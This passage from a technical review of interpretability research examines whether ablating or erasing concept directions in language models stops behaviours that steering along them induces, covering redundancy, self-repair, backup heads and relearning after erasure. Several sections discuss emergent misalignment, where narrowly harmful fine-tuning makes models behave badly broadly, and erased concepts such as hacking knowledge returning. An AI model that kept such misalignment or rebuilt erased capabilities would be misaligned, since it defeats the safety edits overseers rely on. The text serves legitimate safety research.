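x′ = x − Σᵢ (x·qᵢ)qᵢ

where the qᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the directions to remove. In one version x is the steering vector, edited before they add it. In the other, x is the network's activation at every layer and token while the unedited steering vector acts.

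A small example shows why the results can differ. Suppose a vector adds 1 to the first coordinate, a later layer copies the first coordinate into the second, and the output depends only on the second. Zeroing the vector's second coordinate changes nothing, because it is already zero, but zeroing that coordinate in the activations at every layer blocks the effect.

The table shows how much of each steering effect remained after the removal of other families that move the same outcome.

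| Source of the steering vector | Outcome | Removed from the vector | Removed from the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | Play | 92% | 61% |
| Model's own choices | Play | 92% | 40% |
| Descriptions of risk-takers | Questionnaires | 72% | 38% |
| Personality profiles | Questionnaires | 76% | 32% |

The vectors were largely separate where they entered the network, but their effects came to depend on shared directions later in the network. This qualifies the argument from redundancy. A network may be steerable from several places, but if the effects later depend on the same directions, editing those directions could block them all.

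The questionnaire figures for removal from the vector are averages over removing one other family at a time. When Kocielnik and colleagues simultaneously removed all the other families that move the questionnaire results, only 7% of the effect remained for the descriptions and 33% for the personality profiles. Removing one family at a time had hidden most of the dependence, as Danilov and colleagues warn it can.

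The team also stripped the steering vectors of twelve "shortcut" directions for surface features such as quantities, task wording and response format. This left 32% of the task instructions' effect on play, compared with 74% for the model's own choices. Much of the supposed risk direction apparently represented larger numbers.

Removing the shortcut directions from the activations during the questionnaires eliminated almost all of the steering effect, while removing a random subspace of the same size left 99% of it. But removing the shortcut directions also changed the answers of unsteered models, so it may have disrupted their ability to give numerical answers at all. The part-of-speech experiments with LEACE had the same problem, and a random control doesn't solve it.

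These experiments test whether removing the direction blocks steering, not whether it stops a model from taking risks when it isn't steered. They provide evidence about how adding the direction affects the output, but only indirect evidence about whether the model needs the direction to take risks.

### Directions whose removal works

Sentiment is an early example of a direction that passes both tests. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) had a model continue a glowing film review while they added increasingly negative multiples of a sentiment direction. The continuations became steadily more negative and stayed mostly coherent.

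The removal test used film reviews that contained a comma and that the model Pythia-2.8B classified correctly, so its accuracy started at 100%. Ablating the sentiment direction at every token and layer lowered accuracy to 62%. Guessing scores 50%, so the model lost 76% of its accuracy above chance. Ablating random directions changed the results by less than 1%.

Pythia stored sentiment in more than one place, copying the sentiment of a phrase onto the comma that followed. Ablating the sentiment direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, and replacing the entire activation at each comma with an average one lowered it by 19, so nearly all the task-relevant information at the commas lay along that direction. The copies did not prevent removal here, because ablating the direction at every token reaches all the copies that share it.

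The remaining 12 points above chance show that removal was incomplete. Tigges and colleagues suggest that sentiment might split into more specific features and that self-repair might explain some of what their analysis missed.

In 2025, Soligo and colleagues found a similar direction for *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on narrowly harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. They extracted the direction from such a model as a difference in means and used it both to induce and to reduce misalignment. They argued that models trained on different harmful datasets converge on nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8.

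Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the convergence but confirm that ablation can work. After they trained Olmo-3.1-32B on bad medical advice, 4.48% of its responses were misaligned and coherent. Ablating the model's own misalignment direction cut this by 71%, to 1.30%. When they instead ablated a direction taken from a copy of Olmo trained on insecure code, the medical model's rate rose to 15.28%.

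The medical and insecure-code directions were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of −0.04, while the directions for medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77. Li and colleagues conclude that a misalignment direction depends on the training data, so an auditor can't assume that one model's direction will work on another. This mismatch explains why ablating the borrowed direction failed to reduce misalignment, but not why it tripled the rate. A random-direction control would help show whether the increase was specific to the insecure-code direction or whether ablating any large component would have had a similar effect.

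*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a stronger result for a subspace of several directions. Adding these directions to an untouched model produced broad misalignment, at a rate that exceeded the fine-tuned model's when they were added at high strengths. Projecting the subspace out of the activations throughout fine-tuning kept the misalignment rate at 0.0%, whereas projecting out a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. The subspace overlaps with a direction for behaving as an assistant, but removing only the part perpendicular to that direction gave the same result. This is evidence against the explanation that the removal worked by damaging assistant behaviour in general. The experiment shows that the subspace was necessary for misalignment to form, but not that removing it would eliminate misalignment a model has already learned.

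Refusal in chat models can also be both induced and removed along a direction, as *Centered Ablation* notes.

### Ablating a direction the network doesn't use

When ablation fails, the experimenter may have removed the wrong direction. A probe is trained to find the direction that best separates two classes, but the network's output may depend on a different one.

Tigges and colleagues compared five ways of finding the sentiment direction. One of them, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns a direction by its effect on the output: swapping the activations' components along it between a positive and a negative text should swap the model's answers. In GPT-2 small, a probe's direction was slightly better than the DAS direction at sorting words by sentiment, with 89% accuracy against 86%. The ranking reversed when the researchers used the directions to change the output. In Pythia-1.4B, swapping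 the component along the DAS direction flipped 53.5% of the answers on real film reviews, compared with 16.8% for the probe's direction, 17.4% for the difference in means and 0.6% for a random direction. An ablation experiment with the probe's direction could therefore greatly underestimate how much the model depends on sentiment. (DAS has its own risk, which Tigges and colleagues acknowledge. Because it trains on the output, it may find a direction that works by creating unnatural activations.)

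Ordinary data preparation can make the problem worse. Researchers often divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before training a probe. To return to the original coordinates, they must divide the probe's weights by the same numbers, which enlarges the weights on coordinates that barely vary. Jiang found an extreme case in Mamba-130M, a small language model fine-tuned to track whether the number of ones so far in a string of bits is odd or even. The probe's direction accounted for no more of the activation's variance than a random direction, and ablating it reduced the model's accuracy by only 0.02%. Removing 256 directions found by INLP eliminated 89% of the model's accuracy above chance, compared with about 1% for 256 random directions.

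Jiang trained small models from scratch on two tasks, one with bits and one with permutations, and found the same pattern. Ablating a single direction reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%, whereas removing the INLP subspace reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of ten cases. In the tenth case, new probes performed close to chance in one of the four runs, yet the model still solved the task. INLP also removes correlated features, so the large losses do not measure only how much the models needed the information. But they do show that the small losses from ablating single directions were not evidence that the models could do without it.

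A large drop in accuracy after ablation can also be misleading. In one of Jiang's models, trained to track bracket nesting depth, ablating the probe's direction reduced accuracy by close to a third, yet a new probe could recover the depth as well as before. The ablation had changed the format later layers relied on without erasing the information.

The effect of ablation also depends on the layer. In a version of Mamba-130M fine-tuned on brackets, probes were most accurate at layer 23 (99.0%), but ablating the direction there lowered performance by only 0.7 points. Ablating it at layer 19 lowered performance by 46 points, though the drop varied widely between training runs. An experimenter who ablated only at layer 23 would have concluded that the direction hardly mattered.

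### Zero as an abnormal value

Ablation can also fail because it sets a component to zero, which may be an unusual value for that component. According to *Centered Ablation*, activations in the last layer of a language model cluster far from the origin, around one shared direction. In three models, the average activation on ordinary prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.83 to 0.99 with the average over all prompts. If a concept direction overlaps with this shared direction, every activation has a large component along the concept direction, whether or not the concept is present.

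Suppose activations average (10, 0) without the concept and (8, 2) with it. The difference in means is (−2, 2), which gives the unit vector v = (−0.71, 0.71). The component along v is −7.1 without the concept and −4.2 with it. Setting this component to zero moves both averages to (5, 5), so it changes the activations without the concept more than those with it.

After the ablation, linear probes can no longer detect the concept, because the two means coincide. But suppose a later layer switches the behaviour on when the second coordinate exceeds 1. That coordinate was 0 without the concept and 2 with it, and the ablation makes it 5 in both cases, so the behaviour is now on for every input. Marshall and colleagues instead set the component along the concept's direction to its average over inputs without the concept, which would move (8, 2) to (10, 0) and leave (10, 0) unchanged.

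This may be how ablating a misalignment direction from another model could increase misalignment, although Li and colleagues' results don't establish it. Also, if v has a cosine similarity of ω with the shared direction, only a fraction √(1 − ω²) of its length is left for separating inputs with the concept from inputs without it.

### Edits that later layers undo

An ablation at one layer lasts only until a later layer writes the component back. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) appears to give a clear example, using the direction that best separates Chinese from English sentences in the 24-layer model Qwen 3.5-2B. Adding this direction at layer 17 raised the share of Chinese text in the model's responses to English prompts from 0% to 95%. Adding it with greater strength at layer 18 raised the share to 99%, while adding a random vector of the same size produced only 3%.

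The effect of removing the direction depended on the layer. On Chinese prompts, 89% of the characters in the model's output were Chinese. Ablating the direction at any one early or middle layer left this share unchanged, but ablating it at the last layer reduced it to 18%. This is presumably because later layers could recover the language from the rest of the activation, and no layers follow the last one.

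The two edits also differed in size. Srivastav's ablation set the component to its average over equal numbers of Chinese and English sentences, which moves a typical Chinese activation halfway to the English average. Steering toward English at layer 18, which cut the Chinese share to 0.3%, moved it by twice the distance between the two averages, or four times as far as the ablation. Some of the apparent robustness to removal may therefore come from the smaller edit. The last layer is also a poor place to test removal, because steering there made the text collapse into repetition.

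*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* includes a version of this test that adds a task vector at one layer and subtracts the same vector at a later one. The vector's effect survived only if the subtraction came late in the network, so the models had not quickly copied the effect into another form. A concept that comes from the prompt is probably harder to cancel, because every layer can use attention to collect it again from other tokens.

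Ablating at every layer, as Jalal-Kamali and Tigges and colleagues did, rules out such a return along the ablated direction, though not along others.

### Behaviours spread over a whole text

Some behaviours depend on many words, and a single direction may affect only the most obvious ones. *Centered Ablation* tested this with happy, sad, angry and afraid text, editing only the last layer. Ordinary ablation changed the judged emotion by an average of 2.9 points. Subtracting three times the component removed 60% of the emotion's typical words but lowered the judged emotion by only 19 points. It also changed more than half of the model's answers to unrelated questions. For anger, the direction mostly affected the punctuation of shouted dialogue, and after it was removed, the anger appeared in the narration instead. Removal is much easier in sentiment classification because the answer is a single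 word.

Broad behaviours are also hard to measure, which can make both tests fail. *Detection ≠ Reliable Control* (Jisun, 2026) tested directions in three models for two kinds of empathy: sharing a person's feelings and showing an understanding of their situation. Probes could detect both kinds. Adding the direction for shared feelings raised a classifier's score by 0.29 in Qwen, about 26% of the natural gap between responses to emotional and neutral prompts. The rise was 8% of that gap in Llama and 4% in Gemma.

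Adding the direction for understanding produced no measurable change in any model, but ablating it at every layer lowered the classifier's score for understanding in Gemma, even after Jisun adjusted for response length. The direction therefore appears to be necessary but not sufficient, the opposite of what the weak form predicts. However, the classifier could not reliably tell apart the responses in 16 pairs that were equally warm but differed in how much understanding they showed. It might have missed a real effect of adding the direction, so the result is weak evidence against the asymmetry.

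The predicted pattern is that adding a direction has a strong effect and removing it has none. The language direction comes closest to this pattern, but only at some layers and with unequal edits. For the other directions in the table, adding and removing both have partial or large effects.

| Study | Direction | Effect of adding | Effect of removing | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jalal-Kamali | Clarifying questions | Rate rises from 40% to 86% | 21 → 9 and 23 → 5 of 50 | Random ablation: 19 and 23 of 50 |
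| Kocielnik and colleagues | Risk-taking | Moves play or questionnaire answers, depending on the vector | 32–61% of the steering effect remains after removal from the activations | Random subspaces of the same size |
| Tigges and colleagues | Sentiment | Continuations turn negative | Accuracy falls from 100% to 62% (chance is 50%) | Random ablation: under 1% change |
| Li and colleagues | Emergent misalignment | Induces misalignment, in Soligo and colleagues' earlier work | Rate falls from 4.48% to 1.30% | Direction from another model: rises to 15.28% |
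| *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* | Several directions for a persona | Misalignment exceeds the fine-tuned model's rate | 0.0% when removed throughout fine-tuning | Random subspace: 27.5% |
| Srivastav | Chinese or English | Chinese share rises from 0% to 95% | 89% → 89% at early and middle layers, 18% at the last | Random push: 3% |
| Jisun | Two kinds of empathy | Shared feelings: 4–26% of the natural gap; understanding: no measurable change | Understanding: score falls in one of three models | Random directions |

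## Switching off parts: redundancy and self-repair

When removing a direction only partly stops a behaviour, researchers usually attribute this to redundancy, meaning that the network holds the concept in several places and the edit reached only some of them. To test this, they switch off one part of a network and measure how the other parts respond. The other parts often compensate, but some of the compensation does not come from spare copies of the concept, and some of it should hinder steering as much as it hinders removal.

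### Five things called redundancy

A concept may occupy *several directions in one layer*. Ablating one leaves the others, while LEACE removes all the linear ones together. (The number of INLP rounds does not reveal how many there are.)

The model may also store *copies at other layers or token positions*, as Pythia does with sentiment at commas. An edit to one token misses the copies on other tokens, which attention can retrieve later. Editing every token at one layer prevents copies in earlier layers from bypassing the edit, because later layers receive only the edited activations. The concept then returns only if those activations still contain something from which a later layer can rebuild it.

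After a concept is erased at one layer, later layers can often rebuild it because the remaining activations still record the words of the text. This *recomputation from the input* probably explains why ablating Srivastav's language direction at early layers changed nothing. Preventing it requires edits at every layer. Fitting LEACE layer by layer keeps the concept from returning in any form a linear probe could read at the edited points, while ablating one direction at every layer only keeps it from returning along that direction.

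*Spare components* write the concept only when the usual components don't. They are a serious problem when switching off components, but less so when editing directions. If the usual component and the spare write along the same direction, ablating that direction at every layer removes the output of both. If the spare uses a different direction, an eraser fitted on the unedited network can miss it, because the spare wasn't writing the concept when the fitting data was collected. Belrose and colleagues avoid this by fitting the erasers in layer order, each with the earlier ones already applied.

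A network can also infer a concept from related ones, such as gender from profession. If the two are correlated, no edit can remove all information about gender while keeping all information about profession. LEACE removes the linear part of the inference, along with some information about the related concept, as in the chest X-rays.

| Kind of redundancy | LEACE at one layer | One direction ablated at every layer | LEACE fitted layer by layer |
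|---|---|---|---|
| Several directions in one layer | Removes linear copies | Removes only what lies along that direction | Removes linear copies |
| Copies at other layers or tokens | Removes linear copies on the tokens it edits | Removes copies that share the direction | Removes linear copies |
| Recomputation from the input | Fails | Blocks a return along that direction | Blocks a linear return |
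| Spare components | Fails if the spare acts later | Works if the spare writes along that direction | Blocks a linear return |
| Inference from related concepts | Removes the linear part until a later layer infers the concept again | Mostly fails | Removes the linear part and damages related concepts |

Switching off a single head or neuron blocks none of the five. If a behaviour survives, that is therefore weak evidence that an eraser would fail too. Most of the evidence for redundancy still comes from experiments of this kind.

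### Backup heads in GPT-2

The best-known example comes from GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers. Each attention layer consists of several *heads*, which work in parallel and add their outputs to the residual stream. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how these heads complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once.

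Some heads detect the repeated name. Others use that information to stop the *name mover* heads from attending to it, and the name movers copy the remaining name to the output. A few *negative* name movers lower the score of the correct name, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues suggest may protect the model from large losses when it is wrong.

Then they switched off the name movers, and other heads began to copy the name. These *backup name movers* do not normally copy names in such sentences.

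The backup heads are only part of the compensation. McDougall and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, measured how every later head changed after they ablated the three main name movers, and found that two negative heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair in the original example. A negative head lowers the score of a word that earlier layers are promoting. Without the name movers, "Mary" is promoted less, so the negative heads suppress it less. The name movers' output affects the backup heads differently, by changing how much attention they pay to the names.

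Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, add two observations suggesting that the backup heads are real spare capacity. On ordinary text, these heads sometimes move names even when the main heads are intact. They also start moving names when given the activation that the main heads normally read. The term "backup" therefore describes their role on one type of sentence, where the main heads act first.

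In 2023 McGrath and colleagues reported similar compensation when they ablated whole layers of a model on a dataset of factual statements. They called it the *Hydra effect*, after the mythical monster that grows new heads. They also described *erasure*, in which later MLP layers partly cancel what earlier layers wrote. The size of a layer's own contribution to the answer did not clearly predict how much the output changed when they ablated that layer.

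### How much later layers restore

Rushing and Nanda suspected that removing a whole layer was too drastic, so they removed single heads, on ordinary text. They first computed a head's *direct effect* (DE), which is how much its output adds to the logit of the correct next token, ignoring any influence through later layers. Then they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured how the logit changed:

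self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Say a head has a direct effect of 0.5. Its output on unrelated text has a direct effect near zero, so ΔDE is about −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is about −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Across a million tokens, many heads in the later layers of Pythia-1B showed self-repair, as did heads in models from other families. The repair was usually incomplete, so ablating a head still lowered the correct token's logit on average. The amount of repair varied enormously between heads and, for the same head, between tokens, so Rushing and Nanda reject any rule such as "late heads are repaired by 70%". For some heads, the direct effect did not predict the change in the logit. On some tokens, the repair exceeded the loss, and the model predicted better without the head.

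Some of the restored score comes from normalisation. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the final activation by a factor S that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the activation, because components that promote the same token tend to point the same way. Dividing by the smaller factor S′ then enlarges everything that remains:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1)·logit + (S/S′)·ΔDE

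Small changes in length are enough. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head supplies 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit becomes 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a fall of 0.21 instead of the expected 0.5. More than half the loss is recovered without any other component changing its output. For one head in Pythia-160M, the ratio was above 1 on 91% of the tokens where the head mattered most. When Rushing and Nanda set the head's output to zero, the ratio was above 1 on all of those tokens.

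They estimate this effect at "around 30%" but define that figure in two ways. Their measurement, which limits each token's value to between 0 and 100%, is a share of the head's direct effect. Elsewhere they describe the figure as a share of the self-repair. The difference is large. If the direct effect is 0.5 and the self-repair is 0.3, then 30% of the direct effect is 0.15, which is half of the self-repair. They treat the number as a rough indication.

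How much of the loss normalisation restores also depends on what the experimenter measures. Suppose a rival token had a logit of 12, so that the correct token led by 3. Removing the head cuts the lead to 2.5, and normalisation raises it to 2.55, restoring a tenth of the loss. This may help explain why *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), which measured the gap between two answers, could attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation it examined to normalisation.

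### Spare parts and counterweights

Rushing and Nanda traced another part of the repair to individual neurons in the last MLP layer. In Pythia-160M, the neuron that contributed most to the repair of one head usually had a negative effect on the correct token, and this effect became less negative when they ablated the head. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 often compensated for a tenth or more of an ablated head's direct effect. The neurons responsible for the repair varied with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

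A neuron that stops subtracting and a spare head that starts adding can give the same self-repair score. Suppose the main head adds 1.0 to the right answer. The table shows the total that this head and a later component add to the right answer, for four ways the later component might behave.

| Later component | Intact | Main head removed | Both removed | Main head doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
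| Does nothing | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Always adds 0.7 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Adds 0.7 only if the main head is silent | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Subtracts 70% of what the main head adds | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

In the last two rows, removing the main head causes a drop of only 0.3, so self-repair is 0.7. Most of the support for the answer survives in the row with the spare component, but none survives in the row with the subtracting component, or *counterweight*, where the removal has worked completely.

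The spare and the counterweight also affect steering differently. With the spare, doubling the main head's output raises the total by 1.0, while removing that output lowers the total by 0.3. The weak form of the claim predicts this asymmetry. The counterweight weakens steering and removal equally, so either one changes the total by 0.3.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair in general is the work of counterweights. They gave four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters statements to judge true or false, in pairs that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two *core* neurons carried a little over half of the effect on the verdict. They set these neurons to a series of values, which they call doses:

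a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two statements of a pair, and Δ is its activation on the partner statement minus its activation on the current one. A λ of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes its information about which of the two statements it is, and −1 gives it the activation it has on the partner statement.

An ordinary ablation applies a dose that nobody chose. If a core neuron has a value of 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, setting it to zero while the model processes the true statement is a dose of −3. This pushes the neuron well past its value on the false statement rather than deleting the signal.

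For each later component r, Ahmad and colleagues measured the contribution E to the correct verdict at each dose and fitted a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r·λ

Of the 81 components that the core could influence, 68 had a slope γ that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights, with a negative slope. Lines fitted on three doses predicted the results at two others well (R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model). Over the full range of doses, one Gemma neuron went from lowering the correct verdict's lead by 2.1 to raising it by 3.9. Slopes also tended to be steeper where the component's input weights aligned more closely with the core's output, as one would expect of a connection that is always there. In GPT-2's name-copying task, seven of the ten testable heads followed a line, and all seven were counterweights.

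The straight lines are good evidence against a switch that stays off until the main signal fails, but weaker evidence against spare capacity that comes in gradually. A head that contributes 0 when the core is intact and 0.7 when the core's signal is gone also lies on a falling line. A counterweight would instead make a negative contribution in the intact network, as the Gemma neuron clearly did. Ahmad and colleagues chose components that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold elsewhere.

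If the linear relationship holds more widely, the asymmetry between erasing and steering has less support. A component that responds in proportion to a change will resist it in either direction. Self-repair makes erasing harder than steering only if losing the signal triggers it but strengthening the signal doesn't, which would produce a kink in the response. The experiments did not test doses above 1, where such a kink might appear.

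*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a way to find dormant backups by ablating each candidate twice, once with the main components in place and once without them, and looking for candidates whose effect rises. In the table, the spare's effect rises from 0 to 0.7. But the counterweight's effect also rises, from −0.7 to 0, so an experimenter needs to look at both readings, not just the difference. This test would miss a copy that always adds 0.7, because its effect is the same both times.

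### How many neurons carry a fact

Factual knowledge is harder to remove, because no single part seems to hold it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap tested how many neurons they had to change before a model got a fact wrong. For 15 of 18 test facts, the number was between 44 and 273, according to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026).

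One of the facts was that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*. After the intervention, the model named Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American writer. It had lost the fact but apparently inferred an answer from related concepts it still had, such as the author's region and fame. The same process could produce the right answer for a fact where the remaining concepts leave fewer possibilities.

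The 273 neurons are only about 0.06% of the roughly 460,000 in a model of this size. Needing to change many neurons also doesn't mean that each holds a copy of the fact. If the right answer leads the runner-up by 5 points, and 200 neurons each add 0.05 to the right answer's score, an experimenter would have to switch off 100 of them to remove the lead, although none could produce the answer alone. The fact would be *distributed*, meaning that each neuron supplies a part of it. It would be redundant only if some small group of neurons were enough by itself.

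According to 凤凰网, removing more of the relevant neurons lowered the probability of the right answer step by step. This would happen if each neuron contributed a little to the answer, whereas if the network held several full copies, the probability should stay high until the last copy was removed. A better test would switch off all the neurons involved, then restore small groups one at a time to see whether any group can bring the answer back on its own.

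Similar numbers appear for abilities that nobody considers hard to locate. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a model's verb agrees with its subject. So the facts in Shone and Dunlap's study don't look unusually well protected.

Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network. If so, components in different layers that write the same concept probably write it along similar directions, and ablating one direction in every layer should remove many of the copies.

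The other result concerns the cost. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Switching it off to remove the hacking knowledge would also weaken the biblical answer, even though the two topics have nothing in common except the name. (A companion study by Shone and Dunlap applies the same tools to unlearned models.)

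### Training a network to keep one copy

If training creates redundancy, different training might reduce it. In February 2026, Ye and Cui (2026), in *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, tried to make a model store five concepts in fixed places. They set aside 16 of the 3,072 residual-stream coordinates in Phi-3-Mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, for dogs, cats, animals, food and programming. The procedure had two stages:

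1. At every layer, write the correct values into the 16 coordinates by hand (a fixed positive number if the response needs the concept, zero if not) while training the model on ordinary text prediction.
2. Stop writing them in, and add a penalty for the squared difference between the model's own values there and the correct ones.

Neither stage penalises other copies of the concepts, so the model could fill in the 16 coordinates without using them and keep using its own versions in the remaining 3,056.

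The model came to use the coordinates for concepts such as dogs and animals. When Ye and Cui forced the coordinates for dogs and animals on, a request for a funny story produced a story about a dog. With animals on and dogs off, the story was about an owl and a squirrel. The only evidence that this control works is sample stories like these, so it is unclear how often it fails.

To look for other copies, Ye and Cui trained linear probes on the original model with all its coordinates and on the retrained model without the 16.

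| Concept | Original model | Retrained model, other coordinates only |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 70.2% | 59.9% |
| Cats | 77.8% | 59.7% |
| Animals | 82.0% | 72.2% |
| Food | 84.0% | 74.6% |
| Programming | 97.5% | 93.2% |
| Average of the five | 82.3% | 71.9% |
| Finance (no fixed coordinates) | 87.0% | 85.4% |

The copies elsewhere weakened by about 10 points on average, compared with 1.6 points for a concept that the training did not target. Ye and Cui's explanation is that a second copy takes up capacity the model could use for something else, so training gradually removes it once a reliable copy exists.

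This suggests that redundancy is partly a product of training. The pressure against it seems weak, however. Giving up 16 coordinates raised perplexity only from 11.04 to 11.16, so the model had spare capacity, and after about 100 million tokens of training, a probe reading elsewhere in the model could still identify programming with 93% accuracy. Some of the information may also have moved into a nonlinear form that linear probes can't read. Ordinary training doesn't encourage this kind of consolidation, because nobody supplies perfect labels in a fixed location.

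The experiment separates two questions that the word "redundancy" tends to merge: whether copies of a concept remain, and which copy the later layers use. Switching off the dog coordinates was enough to keep dogs out of the sample story, even though other copies remained, because the later layers used the copy in those coordinates.

### When an ablation has little effect

An ablation may change little because the ablated part was doing nothing. This is the simplest alternative to the explanation researchers often give, that the network has a backup. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero at each step in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Weak activations add little to the residual stream, so the other 7.8% had little to replace.

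Rushing and Nanda first assumed that self-repair was purposeful, but the role of normalisation made them doubt it. Some apparent repair may be a side effect of how the network handles the unnatural activations that ablation creates. They recommend replacing a head's output with its output on other text rather than with zero, and holding the normalisation factor fixed.

They offer one hypothesis under which spare capacity would be normal. If each layer refines the model's prediction of the next token, several heads may be able to perform the same task, and the first to perform it may also write a signal that the task is finished. Ablating that head would remove the signal too, so a later head would perform the task. In GPT-2 Medium, one head's direct effect shrank when they added its own output to its input, as it would if the head responded to such a signal.

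But they also informally observe that heads for basic jobs, such as attending to the previous token, do not seem to have backups. Removal should be easier in those cases.

Each explanation for a weak effect makes a prediction that an experimenter can check:

| Explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The network does not use the ablated part | Ablate it together with other candidates and see whether it matters then |
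| The experimenter chose the wrong direction or baseline | Train a new probe after the edit, and use a natural value in place of zero |
| The right answer had a large lead | Measure the lead as well as the answer |
| Normalisation enlarged what was left | Hold the normalisation factor at its original value |
| A counterweight relaxed | Measure its contribution in the intact network and at several doses |
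| A spare component started to act | Ablate the candidate with and without the main component |
| Later layers recomputed the concept | Repeat the edit at every layer |

Few studies run more than two or three of these. Joint ablation is probably the most informative, because parts that compensate for each other should matter more together than their separate effects suggest. In the models with two core neurons, Ahmad and colleagues found that, at low doses, changing both neurons moved the later components by more than the sum of changing each alone. They attribute the excess to the signal that one core neuron still carries when only the other is changed. This is redundancy, since both neurons carry the same information at the same time.

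## Training experiments: whether an erased concept returns

Self-repair happens without any change to a network's weights. If training continues during or after a removal, the weights can also change so that the network encodes the concept in a new way. This depends mainly on whether the concept is useful for the training task.

### Relearning after pruning

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) ran an early test on small language models they had fine-tuned to label names in text. They ranked the neurons by how differently they responded to place names, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the models on the same task. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect labeller. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

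| Model and neurons pruned | Before | After pruning | 2 epochs later | 8 epochs later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

The concept came back in different places. In DistilBERT, the share of neurons that responded strongly to place names fell from 22% to 9% in the last layer and rose from 14% to 20% in layer 4. Neurons that had responded to related concepts often began to represent the erased one. One that had responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze" later responded to "Maltese" and "Damascus" as well.

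This shows that a pruned concept can return, but it is weak evidence that any of the concept survived the pruning. The original fine-tuning had taken only three epochs, so two epochs of retraining is not obviously faster than learning from scratch. In DistilGPT2, pruning the place-name neurons did less damage than pruning random ones, so the task may not have depended on them much. The retraining data also contained labelled place names, so it directly trained the model to recognize them again.

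### A new encoding under a fixed projection

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a November study from the company Goodfire, worked out what happens when the removal stays in place during training. Their simplest model is linear. The input x contains several core features and one unwanted feature, s. An encoder W turns x into an activation, a fixed projection P deletes the directions that held s at the start, and an output with weights w reads what is left:

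ŷ = wᵀPWx

Training continues for W and w. Let W_s be the column of W that writes s into the activation, and let δ be the slope of the loss with respect to the prediction (for squared error, the prediction minus the target). Gradient descent changes W_s at the rate

dW_s/dt = −(Pw) · E[δs]

Three things follow from this formula:

1. The old encoding stays frozen. Every update to W_s points along Pw, which has no component in the deleted directions.
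2. A new encoding grows along Pw, the part of the output's weights that survives the projection. This is the direction the output already uses to read the core features.
3. The growth starts immediately. In a trained model the errors are uncorrelated with s, so E[δs] is zero. Once the projection deletes s from the prediction, E[δs] becomes −β, where β is the weight that the best linear predictor gives to s.

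Neither Pw nor E[δs] depends on how much of the new encoding already exists, so the encoding can grow from zero after an exact removal. If its growth rate were proportional to its size, an exact removal would be permanent, because nothing would be left to grow.

Suppose the target is c + s, where c and s are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and s is the concept to erase. The activation is (c, s), and the output adds the two coordinates. Projecting out the second coordinate leaves the prediction c and the error δ = −s, so E[δs] = −1 and Pw = (1, 0). One gradient step of size 0.1 changes the activation to (c + 0.1s, s). The projection still deletes the second coordinate, but the output now receives c + 0.1s, which contains a tenth of the erased concept.

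This also happens in networks with a residual stream, where training gives every layer below the projection the same push to write s along directions that later layers read.

### Repeated erasure and the product code

An obvious remedy is to find the concept's new direction periodically and project that out too. Fel and colleagues tried this in a small residual network with one ReLU layer below the projection and one above it. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. The best possible accuracy on the task was 80.6% with the unwanted feature and 65.2% without it.

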